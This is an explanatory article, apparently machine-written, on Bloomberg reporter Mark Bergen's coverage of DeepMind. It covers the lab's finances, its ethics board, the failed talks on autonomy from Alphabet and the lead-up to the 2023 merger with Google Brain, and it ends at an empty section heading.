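# Mark Bergen and Bloomberg's reporting on DeepMind's independence and its merger with Google Brain

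## Who Mark Bergen is and what he wrote about DeepMind

Mark Bergen is a technology journalist at Bloomberg News in London who has covered Google since the 2010s, including DeepMind, the artificial intelligence laboratory it bought in 2014. DeepMind's founders wanted Google to fund their research while they kept some independence and had outside oversight of what they built. Bloomberg reported on that relationship for years, both before and after Google merged DeepMind with its other AI team, Google Brain, in April 2023. Bergen's colleagues wrote several of the most important stories, and the Wall Street Journal broke the news that DeepMind's talks on autonomy had ended.

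Before he joined Bloomberg, Bergen worked for the trade magazine Ad Age and the technology news site Recode. According to *Bloomberg’s Bergen promoted to senior reporter* (Roush, 2026), he spent more than six years in Bloomberg's San Francisco bureau and now works from London, DeepMind's home city. The startup conference Slush describes his London beat as venture capital, startups and technology across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so he did not mainly cover Google or DeepMind there. In 2022 he published *Like, Comment, Subscribe: Inside YouTube's Chaotic Rise to World Domination*, a book about Google's video platform. When Bloomberg promoted him to senior reporter in January 2026, he kept the regional technology beat, added artificial intelligence and defence, and took on some editing (Roush, 2026).

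### DeepMind, Google Brain and Alphabet

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, according to 9to5Google. Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans. Hassabis thought that people could build AGI and should do so safely and deliberately, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026).

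Few investors shared the first of those beliefs in 2010. According to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay whose title means roughly "DeepMind's past", the venture capitalist Peter Thiel put in $2.3 million and received nearly half the company. Elon Musk followed with $5 million. In 2013 DeepMind raised another $25 million, of which $13.6 million came from Solina Chau, who was investing for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Google had far more to spend. When the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and his students auctioned their company in 2012, DeepMind bid $10 million and Google won with $44 million. These figures are second-hand. The essay's writer, who works at a Chinese AI laboratory, drew on a biography and a documentary about Hassabis and described the result as mostly gossip. Still, the general picture of a founder tired of justifying his company to investors in round after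 round helps explain why Hassabis sold.

The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* describes a bidding war for DeepMind in 2014 between Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Google won, paying $650 million according to Huxiu and "over $500 million" according to GZERO Media's *An inflection point for Microsoft*. Huxiu reports that DeepMind obtained computing resources and the right to run itself, and that Google's central condition was that Hassabis stay. Google also promised an ethics board to oversee DeepMind's most powerful technology, but never made its members public.

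Google already had its own AI team. According to Google DeepMind's account of its history, Google Brain started in 2011 at X, the company's unit for speculative projects, to find out how modern AI could change Google's products. Its research contributed to machine translation and to TensorFlow, the open-source software many engineers use to build AI systems. DeepMind became known for scientific results such as AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. From 2014, one corporate group was paying for both laboratories, but only Google Brain had been founded to improve products.

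In 2015 Google became part of a new holding company, Alphabet, which also owned other businesses, including DeepMind. Introducing an interview with Hassabis for The Verge (2023), the journalist Nilay Patel described DeepMind as a separate company inside Alphabet, while Google kept its own AI team. Alphabet reported DeepMind under Other Bets, the line in its accounts for everything outside Google. Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, told Fortune that the structure allowed Alphabet to set up a unit as an independent company and let it raise money from outside investors. His example was the health company Verily, which had its own board and had taken money from the investment firms Silver Lake and Temasek.

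Pichai's example involved outside shareholders, whose rights a parent company must respect. DeepMind had no outside shareholders after the sale, so it could remain a separate company only as long as Alphabet agreed. Alphabet ended that separation on 20 April 2023, when it combined DeepMind with Google Brain in a new unit, Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive.

Hassabis gave up that post in August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). This left the unit without its own chief executive.

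Bergen discussed Alphabet's structure in public while DeepMind was still a separate company. On 6 September 2017 the analyst Jan Dawson interviewed him for 37 minutes in the Beyond Devices Podcast's *Week 110* (2017). Dawson introduced him as Bloomberg's reporter on Alphabet and Google, who had done the same job at Recode. The podcast's written summary says they discussed how the Alphabet structure was working out, several of the other bets (including DeepMind, Google Fiber, Verily and the longevity company Calico), Google's cloud business and its political troubles. The summary doesn't include Bergen's answers. Without a transcript, the interview shows that he covered DeepMind as part of Alphabet in 2017, but not whether he thought the arrangement was a good one.

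### The stories and their bylines

Bloomberg licenses its journalism to other outlets, which generally keep the reporters' names, so the republished copies can be used to check who wrote a story. Fortune's *Mark Bergen* page and NDTV's *Mark Bergen Bloomberg* page, which index his republished work, together confirm his byline on four stories involving DeepMind, its people or its technology.

| Date | Reporters | Story |
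|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2019 | Giles Turner and Mark Bergen | Suleyman, DeepMind's co-founder, goes on leave from the laboratory |
| 20 January 2024 | Mark Bergen, Benoit Berthelot, Lizette Chapman and Sarah McBride | Google DeepMind scientists talk to investors about founding an AI startup in Paris |
| 25 November 2025 | Mark Bergen and Newley Purnell | Google recovers its position in AI as its Gemini 3 model wins praise |
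| 21 January 2026 | Amy Thomson and Mark Bergen | Technology executives at Davos discuss AI as a geopolitical tool; Hassabis puts China just months behind the United States |

This list may well leave out stories that neither NDTV nor Fortune republished. Outlets republish what suits their readers. For example, NDTV carries the January 2024 story, but it is missing from Fortune's stories for that month.

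Even so, none of the four is mainly about DeepMind's accounts or its negotiations with Google. Two are about people leaving or stepping back from the laboratory, one is about the fortunes of its parent, and the Davos report quotes its chief executive among several others. The Paris story also fits Bergen's London job rather well because it is about venture capital, specifically a financing round that might exceed €200 million for would-be founders who happened to work at Google DeepMind.

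Bergen has reported much more on Google as a whole than on DeepMind, and a good part of that reporting covers friction between the company and its workers. In late 2019 alone, Fortune ran stories with his byline on the working lives of Google's contractors, the firing of four employees whom the company accused of violating data security, and the labour complaint that fired activists planned to file.

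Three other Bloomberg stories closely concern DeepMind, but Bergen did not write at least one of them. Dina Bass alone wrote *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder* (Bass, 2024).

It is unclear whether Bergen wrote the June 2024 Businessweek feature on Google DeepMind's turn towards products. Bloomberg Law's *Google DeepMind Shifts From Research Lab to AI Product Factory* (2024) gives the date and opening of the piece but no reporter's name. PYMNTS's summary, *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, credits only the magazine. Bergen writes for Businessweek, but so do many of his colleagues, so this doesn't establish that he wrote the feature.

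The available evidence also doesn't confirm that Bergen wrote Bloomberg's April 2019 report on the internal group that reviews Google's AI projects. Fortune lists two of his YouTube stories from the middle of that month, so he was writing about Google at the time and his authorship is plausible.

Other reporters' work is essential to the history. Davey Alba and Julia Love (2023) covered the merger for Bloomberg on the day Google announced it, in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*. They had shared a byline with Bergen three months earlier, on Alphabet's decision to cut 12,000 jobs, but he has no credit on the merger story. Bergen's colleagues also wrote Bloomberg's report on DeepMind's 2018 losses. The Financial Times reported staff complaints about Suleyman's management, as Bass acknowledges.

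It tends to become less clear who reported such stories as other outlets repeat them. 9to5Google accurately attributed the news of Suleyman's move to "Bloomberg" but didn't name the reporter. After a few retellings like that, people can easily start crediting the story to the best-known reporter on the beat.

### What the reporting rests on

The most reliable figures in this history come from company filings. As a British company, DeepMind had to file annual accounts on a public register, where reporters could read what it had earned, spent and lost. Alphabet's own accounts are less useful because they combine DeepMind's results with those of Verily and other companies under Other Bets. DeepMind's accounts also have limits. They appear months after the year they cover, and they record payments but not the bargaining behind them. For example, DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies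 that paid it for research, so it doesn't show what an outside customer would have paid. The accounts show that Alphabet kept DeepMind going, but other evidence is needed to establish what Alphabet's executives expected in return.

Some of that evidence comes from emails and memos to staff, which Bergen has often used in covering Google. Fortune lists his July 2022 story on an email in which Pichai told employees that hiring would slow, and the January 2023 story on the job cuts, which also quotes a Pichai email. A memo shows what executives told employees and on what day, and the company can hardly dispute the wording later, but it is much weaker evidence of why they acted. When Hassabis stepped down in August 2026, the messages that he, Pichai and Kavukcuoglu sent were a reliable guide to the new reporting lines. They were also all upbeat, and Hassabis wrote that AGI was "close at hand".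 Axios judged that Google was trying to put a positive spin on the departures. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), published the same week, connected the restructuring with delayed models and a string of senior exits.

To find out the reasons, reporters usually turn to insiders who will talk only if the story doesn't name them. Much of DeepMind's relationship with Google, such as negotiations within the group, did not have to appear in any filing. When Google described the bodies it had set up to review its AI work, it also didn't name their leaders or members, as 9to5Google pointed out. Anonymous sources can fill such gaps, but readers cannot judge how much a source was in a position to know or what the source stood to gain.

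Good reporters signal this in their wording. In NDTV's summary of the January 2024 story on the Paris startup, the scientists "are said to have held discussions" and the venture "may be focused" on a new AI model. The hedges are appropriate because the talks were still going on, and even a well-placed source could not have known how they would end. The story is evidence that scientists were exploring a departure at the time, but it doesn't establish whether they left or on what terms.

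The June 2024 feature drew on interviews with about two dozen Google employees, a large number for a piece of this type. According to PYMNTS, two of them said that pressure had begun to wear people out. Two sources may be enough to establish that some people felt that way, but they can't show how common the feeling was in the unit.

In on-the-record interviews, by contrast, the speaker is known and accountable, but has usually agreed to talk at a time that suits the employer. Bass interviewed both Suleyman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for the story on Suleyman's new job, and much of what they told her is what executives usually say about a new appointment. But Suleyman conceded that Inflection, the startup he was leaving, had not found an effective business model for its chatbot. That remark is more credible than the others because a founder has little reason to invent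 it. In his interview for the June 2024 feature, Hassabis described the release of generative AI products as "an interesting learning curve for all of us". This is also an admission of difficulty, though a mild one, from the person in charge, and it cannot settle whether the employees who complained of pressure were right.

Most of the stories mix these materials, so how well a claim is supported can change from one paragraph to the next. In Bass's article, one unnamed person gave the $4 billion valuation of Inflection, and several described its recent fundraising talks. The company declined to comment. A few paragraphs later, Bass cites a public finding from July 2017 by the UK's data privacy regulator that London's Royal Free Hospital had illegally given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records.

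## DeepMind's losses and who paid for them

DeepMind made its money by doing research for other Alphabet companies. Until 2020, they paid it far less than it spent, and loans from its owner helped cover the difference. Bergen's colleagues at Bloomberg reported on these finances. Nate Lanxon wrote about the 2018 accounts, Amy Thomson about the 2019 accounts, and Thomas Seal about the fall in staff costs in 2022.

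Some of DeepMind's research was for Google itself. In 2017 DeepMind was helping its parent cool server warehouses, according to Business Insider. City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses*, which covers the 2019 accounts, also mentions a project to give the Google Assistant a more natural voice. DeepMind worked on medical algorithms with British hospitals and the US Department of Veterans Affairs too, but its owner was its main customer. Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) attributed the 2019 jump in revenue largely to research and development for Alphabet.

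### The loss in 2018

Lanxon (2019), in *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, reported that DeepMind's revenue had almost doubled in a year, from £54.4 million to £102.8 million, but its loss had grown from £302.2 million to £470.2 million. That year's loss was larger than the £400 million that Lanxon gives as the company's purchase price in 2014.

Staff were the largest expense, at £398 million, nearly twice the 2017 figure. DeepMind was competing for a small number of people. According to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*, leading AI researchers could earn more than $1 million a year because Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft also wanted to hire them.

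Staff costs exceeded revenue by £295.2 million, which leaves £175 million of the loss to explain. Tax accounts for almost none of it. Mind Matters (2019) quotes a Forbes report by Sam Shead that put the loss before tax at £470 million as well. (Tax probably does explain a discrepancy for 2017, when Business Insider gave a pre-tax loss of £281.9 million, about £20 million less than Lanxon's figure.)

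Lanxon didn't itemise the remaining £175 million, but computing was probably the main part. Business Insider had already attributed the near-tripling of costs in 2017 to infrastructure and staff. City AM quotes the 2019 filing, which similarly attributed that year's costs to "a rise in technical infrastructure, staff costs and other related charges". Administration expenses came to £717 million in 2019. Staff accounted for £468 million of that, according to The Standard, leaving about £249 million for everything else. About £25 million more of that year's loss lay outside administration expenses, where interest on DeepMind's borrowing would normally be recorded.

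### The loan that Google waived

At the end of 2018 DeepMind had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including an £883 million loan from its owner. With £102.8 million of revenue, it had no prospect of repaying the debt by itself, but its directors had a written assurance of financial support for at least another year. Such assurances are common within corporate groups and let directors draw up accounts on the assumption that the company will stay in business.

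Thomson (2020), in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*, reported that Google waived a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind in 2019. According to an earlier version of the Bloomberg story, Google's Irish unit waived both the loan and the interest.

DeepMind still reported a loss of £476.6 million for the year in which its parent waived a debt more than twice that size, because a subsidiary doesn't count such a waiver as income. It adds the sum directly to its equity as a capital contribution, as DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) explains. Those accounts, for 2022, show a capital contribution of £1,114.8 million, which matches the waived loan, and describe such contributions as irrevocable and non-refundable. Alphabet's shareholders had therefore paid for the losses permanently.

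The trade publication CFO quoted Business Insider's view that the waiver showed Google's commitment to DeepMind, and that the laboratory seemed unlikely to become profitable soon. The first claim is reasonable, although the waiver cost Google less than the amount waived. Alphabet owned all of DeepMind, so it could take cash out later as a dividend, and in 2023 DeepMind paid it £175 million. The prediction about profit proved wrong almost immediately.

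### How DeepMind became profitable

DeepMind made its first profit, £43.8 million, in 2020. Turnover more than tripled, from £265.5 million to £826.2 million, and the company gave no specific reason, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. ITPro also mentioned a suggestion that "creative accounting" lay behind the rise, but the later accounts openly describe a pricing formula that would produce a profit every year.

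Under this formula, known as cost-plus, DeepMind charges other Alphabet companies what it spends on research for them, plus a margin. The audited figures for 2021 to 2024, in millions of pounds, show the result.

| Year | Turnover | Administration expenses | Of which staff | Turnover above expenses | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 969 | 9% | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | 595 | 7% | 61 |
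| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | 826 | 10% | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | 1,012 | 19% | 174 |

The clearest example is 2022. Staff costs fell by 39%, which the directors put down partly to lower stock-based pay. Other costs rose, but total expenses still fell by £244 million. Turnover fell by £284 million because costs had fallen, whereas a business that sells to the public would hope to keep its revenue when it cuts its wage bill.

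All of DeepMind's turnover in these years came from companies in the same group, at a price the group had set, so the profit doesn't show that outside customers pay for the research. These payments cancel out in Alphabet's consolidated results, since one subsidiary's revenue is another's expense, and only the cost of the research remains. Google may well earn that cost back through search, advertising or cloud computing, but any such earnings appear in Google's results, not DeepMind's. The margin doesn't measure quality either. Tax authorities expect related companies to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would, and DeepMind's auditors reviewed its pricing policy.

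Most of the spending stays within the group as well. Other Alphabet companies employ DeepMind's entire workforce and bill DeepMind for their pay. Its accounts therefore depend on decisions about which company bears a cost, and such a decision seems to have affected the 2024 figures. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for that year shows staff costs rising by £186 million while total expenses fell by £277 million. Everything other than staff dropped from about £564 million to £102 million. The directors attributed the lower total to a reduction in recharges, which are bills from other group companies. Another part of Alphabet probably began to carry costs, perhaps for computing, that it had previously passed on to DeepMind, since the research itself is unlikely to have become so much cheaper during an AI race.

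By the end of 2024, DeepMind had also become a net lender to the rest of Alphabet. Other Alphabet companies owed it £459 million, and it owed them £118 million. It earned £11 million in interest on loans within the group. Its directors still relied on a letter from Google promising support for at least twelve months, as they had when DeepMind was making losses.

DeepMind's accounts for 2025 were due by 30 September 2026, according to CompTrack's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, so the public register may already have newer figures.

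### Leaving Other Bets

In the first quarter of 2023, Alphabet began reporting DeepMind under corporate costs, which it doesn't assign to any single business, instead of under Other Bets. It attributed the change to DeepMind's growing collaboration with the rest of the group. The change came shortly before DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in April.

The change moved no money, but it affected how investors would read the spending. Under Other Bets, DeepMind sat beside ventures that Alphabet expected to succeed or fail as separate businesses, and its costs added to their combined loss. As a corporate cost, its research was presented as something the whole group used and paid for. That was a fairer description of a laboratory whose customers were all inside Alphabet. It also left investors with no separate view of DeepMind, because corporate costs include unrelated items.

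The British accounts cover only DeepMind Technologies Limited, not the larger Google DeepMind unit with its former Google Brain staff in California. In DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers the year of the merger, the directors wrote that the combination had "no impact on the operations of the company". This is believable for the legal entity, which went on selling research to the same group, but it doesn't show how the scientists' work changed.

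### Did the losses weaken DeepMind's position?

Google gave its spending on DeepMind as a reason to refuse it more independence, and the cash figures suggest that this spending put Google in a strong bargaining position. In 2018 DeepMind's revenue covered barely a quarter of its wage bill. The loan from its owner was due within the year, and the promise of further support had to be renewed. To leave Alphabet, the founders would have needed investors willing to put in several hundred million pounds a year, and they had no outside customers to show them.

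The size of the reported loss is much weaker evidence, because it depended on what Alphabet chose to pay. DeepMind's revenue and loss for 2018 imply costs of about £573 million. Had Alphabet paid those costs plus the 7% markup it used in 2022, DeepMind would have received about £613 million and reported a profit of roughly £40 million. Its scientists would have done the same work with the same money from the same source, so the reported loss is little help in judging whether the research was worth having.

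DeepMind was probably worth more to Google than its accounts show. If DeepMind cut a data centre's electricity bill, the saving went to Google. DeepMind also treats all research spending as an immediate expense, so an algorithm that took years to develop usually has no value on its balance sheet. For example, when Google took over DeepMind's health business, DeepMind handed over intellectual property with a book value of nil, according to City AM's report on the 2019 filing.

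*Google DeepMind's London AI drug spinout eyes $50bn valuation* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company spun out of DeepMind, was seeking a valuation of up to $50 billion. That is an asking price for a separate business, years after the loss-making period, so it doesn't change what DeepMind's 2018 accounts recorded. But it shows how little anyone could tell from those accounts about what the research would eventually be worth.

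A commentary listed by MacSurfer, *Alphabet's DeepMind lost $572 million last year. What does it mean?*, defended the spending on different grounds. It compared DeepMind with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which costs about $1 billion a year. The comparison is a reminder that expensive research isn't necessarily failing, but it doesn't help with the question of bargaining power, since governments pay for the collider and no single company owns what physicists find there.

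Even very valuable research would have given DeepMind more bargaining power only if it could withhold that research from Google, and as a company it couldn't. Alphabet controls the vote attached to DeepMind's only share, and by 2022 none of the three founders was a director.

The researchers had more power than the company did, because they could leave. The 2023 accounts list the loss of talent as a business risk, which the 2022 accounts did not. An engineer told Nolan (2026), in *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*, that Google has more recently offered some staff large retention and equity bonuses. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic anyway. Being able to leave is better suited to winning higher pay than to changing how a laboratory is governed, because people who leave lose access to the code and computers and need someone else to pay for new ones.

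The losses probably mattered less than DeepMind's underlying dependence on its owner, which continued after DeepMind became profitable. The owner was still its only source of income and also controlled its access to computing. The engineer who described the bonuses to Nolan said that when something at Google underperforms, the usual remedy is a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities".

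## DeepMind's attempts to gain independence and ethics oversight

DeepMind's founders believed that no single company should control AGI. From 2013 until 2021 they tried to limit Google's control of their laboratory through a contract, a new kind of board and changes to its legal structure. Most of this happened in private. The Economist's magazine 1843 revealed the contract in 2019, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis described the negotiations in between. Bergen contributed a story in August 2019, written with Giles Turner, about Suleyman, who often spoke for DeepMind on the ethics of AI.

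### The ethics board

The journalist Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* in March 2019 that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London, gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, so that Google could not take it over unilaterally.

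The evidence for this is good but limited. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but Hassabis refused to be interviewed. A single person familiar with the sale described the agreement and its legal force, and another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

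Later accounts described the board as more powerful than Hodson had. 9to5Google wrote that it had "sole control" of any AGI that DeepMind created, and according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), it "even held ownership". Hodson mentioned only control. An owner can sell a technology and keep the proceeds, but a panel that controls it may be able to decide only who uses it and how.

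The agreement also concerned technology that didn't exist yet. In MIT Technology Review's *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hassabis said that DeepMind's engineers didn't need ethics advice when planning experiments: "We're nowhere near anything we would be worried about." For the time being, the board was mainly a way of "getting everyone up to speed". Its members included lawyers and businesspeople. Hassabis expected to disclose their names "shortly", but they were never disclosed. He also wanted several computing companies to share a similar outside board.

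By 2019 DeepMind's software had beaten the world's best Go players and outdone its competitors at predicting protein structures. None of these systems was AGI, so the board had no obvious occasion to refuse Google anything. Hodson's account also leaves open who would have decided whether a system counted as AGI. If Google had a say in that, it could have kept the board from ever gaining authority by describing each new system as something less than AGI.

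Enforcing the agreement posed another difficulty, because DeepMind's owner could choose its directors after the sale. If DeepMind and Google were the only parties, those directors would have had to decide whether to take Google to court, and the two companies could have agreed to amend or cancel the contract. The founders would have been in a stronger position if they had signed it personally. Hodson's source, who was close to the deal, thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, but this was an opinion, not a court ruling.

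Hodson also described some informal protections. Many employees felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, which preferred keeping them at DeepMind to losing them to Facebook or Apple. Successes such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, brought Google good publicity. Larry Page, Alphabet's chief executive at the time, was also sympathetic to DeepMind. However, a source suggested that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payment from the sale. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million, although Hodson doubted that money would sway him.

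Page's sympathy helped DeepMind only while he ran Alphabet. He stepped down in December 2019, and Sundar Pichai, who had already objected to DeepMind's plans, succeeded him.

### Project Mario

The founders also tried to change who governed DeepMind as a company. Mallaby reports that these negotiations were code-named Project Mario. One proposal was for a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

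Suppose each member had one vote and a simple majority decided. If DeepMind's three members and Alphabet's three disagreed, whichever side persuaded two of the three independents would win by five votes to four. Alphabet could therefore have lost a vote about a company it owned outright and funded.

But the independents' power would have depended on the voting rule as well as the number of seats. If a decision needed six votes, or two-thirds, DeepMind would have had to persuade all three independents, and Alphabet could have blocked it with the support of just one. If Alphabet had a veto over certain questions, the independents could not have overruled it on those. Their power would also have depended on who appointed them and who could replace them.

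A favourable voting rule alone would not have made the board's decisions binding, because Alphabet held DeepMind's only share and British company law lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority. Alphabet would also have had to give up some of its power as a shareholder, either by contract or by changing who owned the company.

Pichai objected to the plan in November 2016. He ran Google but not Alphabet at the time, so DeepMind was not part of his business. Still, Google was the obvious user of DeepMind's research and would have lost the most if a board with outside members could withhold it.

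Other proposals dealt more directly with ownership. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of the Journal's report, says that DeepMind's leaders suggested a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. In a partial spin-out, Alphabet would have kept some shares while other owners held the rest. British non-profits often have no shareholders, so nobody can buy control of them or collect dividends. Google could still have earned something from a non-profit DeepMind by paying for a licence to use its research, but it would have had to negotiate with a laboratory that was free to refuse.

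The case for independence reached Alphabet's board in 2018, when DeepMind was still making heavy losses. Alphabet's directors answered to its shareholders and would have found it hard to justify covering such losses at a company Alphabet no longer controlled. The talks continued until 2021 without producing a new structure.

### DeepMind Health and the August 2019 story

DeepMind's health work let outsiders see one of its safeguards in operation. In February 2016 the company set up a division called DeepMind Health under Suleyman. Its first product was Streams, an app to warn doctors about patients at risk of acute kidney injury. Because the work required sensitive patient information, Suleyman created an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology.

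The panel's members could speak openly about what they found, but they had no vote in running the company. One of them, Mike Bracken, asked for the accountability and governance powers of a non-executive director. Several people told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed at the request, though DeepMind's spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. Bracken left in December 2017, concerned that the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight. Julian Huppert, who led it, replied that members' freedom to speak had made it "more radical" than Bracken expected. Both views are defensible, because a panel that can publish criticism may well embarrass a company into behaving better but can't stop a decision the company is determined to make.

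In November 2018 Google announced a health division, and the news that DeepMind Health would join it came five days later. Hospitals working with DeepMind had three days' notice, according to documents released under freedom of information law. In 2016 Suleyman had promised that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and Hodson concluded that he seemed to have broken this promise. DeepMind answered that no contract had yet moved to Google, that none would move without the hospital's consent, and that Google could not use the data for its other products.

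If DeepMind's answer was accurate, the hospitals had more power over the transfer than the review panel did. The hospitals had contracts and were outside Alphabet, so Google needed their agreement, but not the panel's, to take over the service.

The following summer, Turner and Bergen (2019) reported in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* that Suleyman was on leave. He was then running DeepMind's "applied" division, which looked for practical uses of its research in fields such as health and energy. A spokeswoman told them, "Mustafa is taking time out right now after 10 hectic years", but didn't say why. Suleyman didn't reply to several emails.

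Turner and Bergen wrote that he had "been placed on leave", which implies that someone else made the decision, while the spokeswoman's words suggest that he made it himself. They also wrote that the leave came "after controversy over some of the projects he led". This wording suggests that the controversy led to the leave, but the story gives only the order of events and doesn't establish a cause.

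The health projects are the only controversy the story describes in detail. The regulator's 2017 finding was about how the Royal Free Hospital had handled patient records, but DeepMind had received those records, and Suleyman apologised. He had built the health team up to 100 people, but he lost day-to-day control of it when it moved to Google in late 2018, and the DeepMind Health brand disappeared.

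By August 2019, however, the regulator's finding was two years old and Google had announced the transfer nine months earlier. Neither event explains why Suleyman went on leave that summer. The Financial Times reported staff complaints about his management, which are a plausible explanation, but Turner and Bergen didn't mention them. Their story is reliable evidence that he was on leave and that DeepMind wouldn't say why, but not that Google was punishing him for the health work or for seeking more independence.

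### Google's two review bodies

Turner and Bergen ended their story with Suleyman's role in overseeing AI at Google. They wrote that he had sat on an outside panel of experts and on a smaller internal group that vetted particular projects.

Both bodies grew out of a dispute over military work. Under Project Maven, Google supplied the Pentagon with AI expertise for analysing drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against it. Google decided not to continue the project and published principles for its use of AI, according to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*.

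The outside panel, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, was supposed to give Google impartial guidance. Its eight members would have considered questions such as whether Google should help improve military drones, according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*. Google would still have made the decisions. One member's appointment caused an outcry over her views on LGBTQ people, another member resigned, and employees pressured the company. Google closed the council in April 2019, ten days after forming it, according to TechRadar's *Google dissolves AI ethics council*.

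Suleyman's place on this council is puzzling because he worked for an Alphabet company, and the eight members Google announced all came from outside Alphabet. He may have had some other role in the council's work, or Turner and Bergen may have described his position loosely.

The internal group lasted longer. It could examine a project before Google went ahead with it, so it probably had more practical influence than the outside council would have. But Google had created the group and could choose its members, change its remit or overrule it, and an employee who disagreed had no outside body to appeal to.

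DeepMind's founders had drafted rules to keep its technology out of autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Singh. The LessWrong forum essay *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* goes further and treats a limit on military use as a condition of the 2014 sale. In 2026, Google nevertheless agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything the government wants, including autonomous weapons, according to the same essay. Alex Turner tried to prevent the agreement, failed and resigned.

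### How the talks ended

In late April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the negotiations over a more autonomous structure had failed. Parmy Olson reported this in the Wall Street Journal the following month, citing people familiar with the matter.

According to Olson's sources, the founders had argued that a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as what they were developing. Google replied that a non-profit structure made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. The Verge found this unsurprising, since Google's executives had often said the company's future lay in AI. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) presumed that Google simply wanted control of the technology.

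Google's financial argument was partly reasonable, since it had already waived its loan to DeepMind and any owner would hesitate to give up a claim to future profits. But Google couldn't have recovered the money it had already spent under any structure, and a licence could have preserved much of the commercial benefit. Google would have found it much harder to replace the right to decide what DeepMind worked on and when its research became a product. The financial explanation is therefore compatible with the explanation that Google wanted control, because Google was paying for control as well as research.

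DeepMind described the outcome more positively, telling The Verge that it had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support. Operational autonomy normally means that a company is free to run its own daily affairs. A parent company can grant this without giving up any legal power and can later withdraw it, as Alphabet did when it merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023.

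Hassabis also told staff that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Olson identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. It was probably the internal group that Turner and Bergen had mentioned, since Suleyman also sat on it in 2021. It was separate from the similarly named outside council that Google closed in 2019.

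By then Suleyman had moved to Google. Fudzilla reported that DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join Google's review board. DeepMind's people were a minority on that board, and nobody reported any independent members. The Project Mario proposal would have given DeepMind as many seats as Alphabet, plus independent members. The Verge noted that Olson's report didn't cover what had become of the original ethics board.

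Hodson had revealed the Review Agreement five months before Turner and Bergen's August 2019 story. Neither article reported that DeepMind had proposed a nine-member board or that its case had gone to Alphabet's directors. The talks were still under way when Suleyman went on leave, and almost two years later Olson reported that they had taken place and failed. Mallaby's book was the first to disclose the code name and the division of seats.

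In July 2026 Hassabis proposed formal oversight from outside the company, through a US standards body for the most advanced AI. It would be similar to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. According to Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, the industry would fund the body, which would work with government and review new models for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* instead places it within the US government. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea.

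The proposed standards body resembles the shared outside board that Hassabis wanted in 2016. It is probably easier to support than Project Mario was, because it would cover Google's rivals too, giving Google less reason to fear falling behind. It is also a different kind of safeguard. It could find a model too dangerous to release, but Google alone would decide what to do with a model that passed.

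## The merger with Google Brain and the pressure to release products

Two years after the autonomy talks failed, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and assigned the new unit to build the AI models behind Google's products. DeepMind's researchers gained access to far more computing power, but their deadlines now depended on what OpenAI and other rivals released.

### What changed on 20 April 2023

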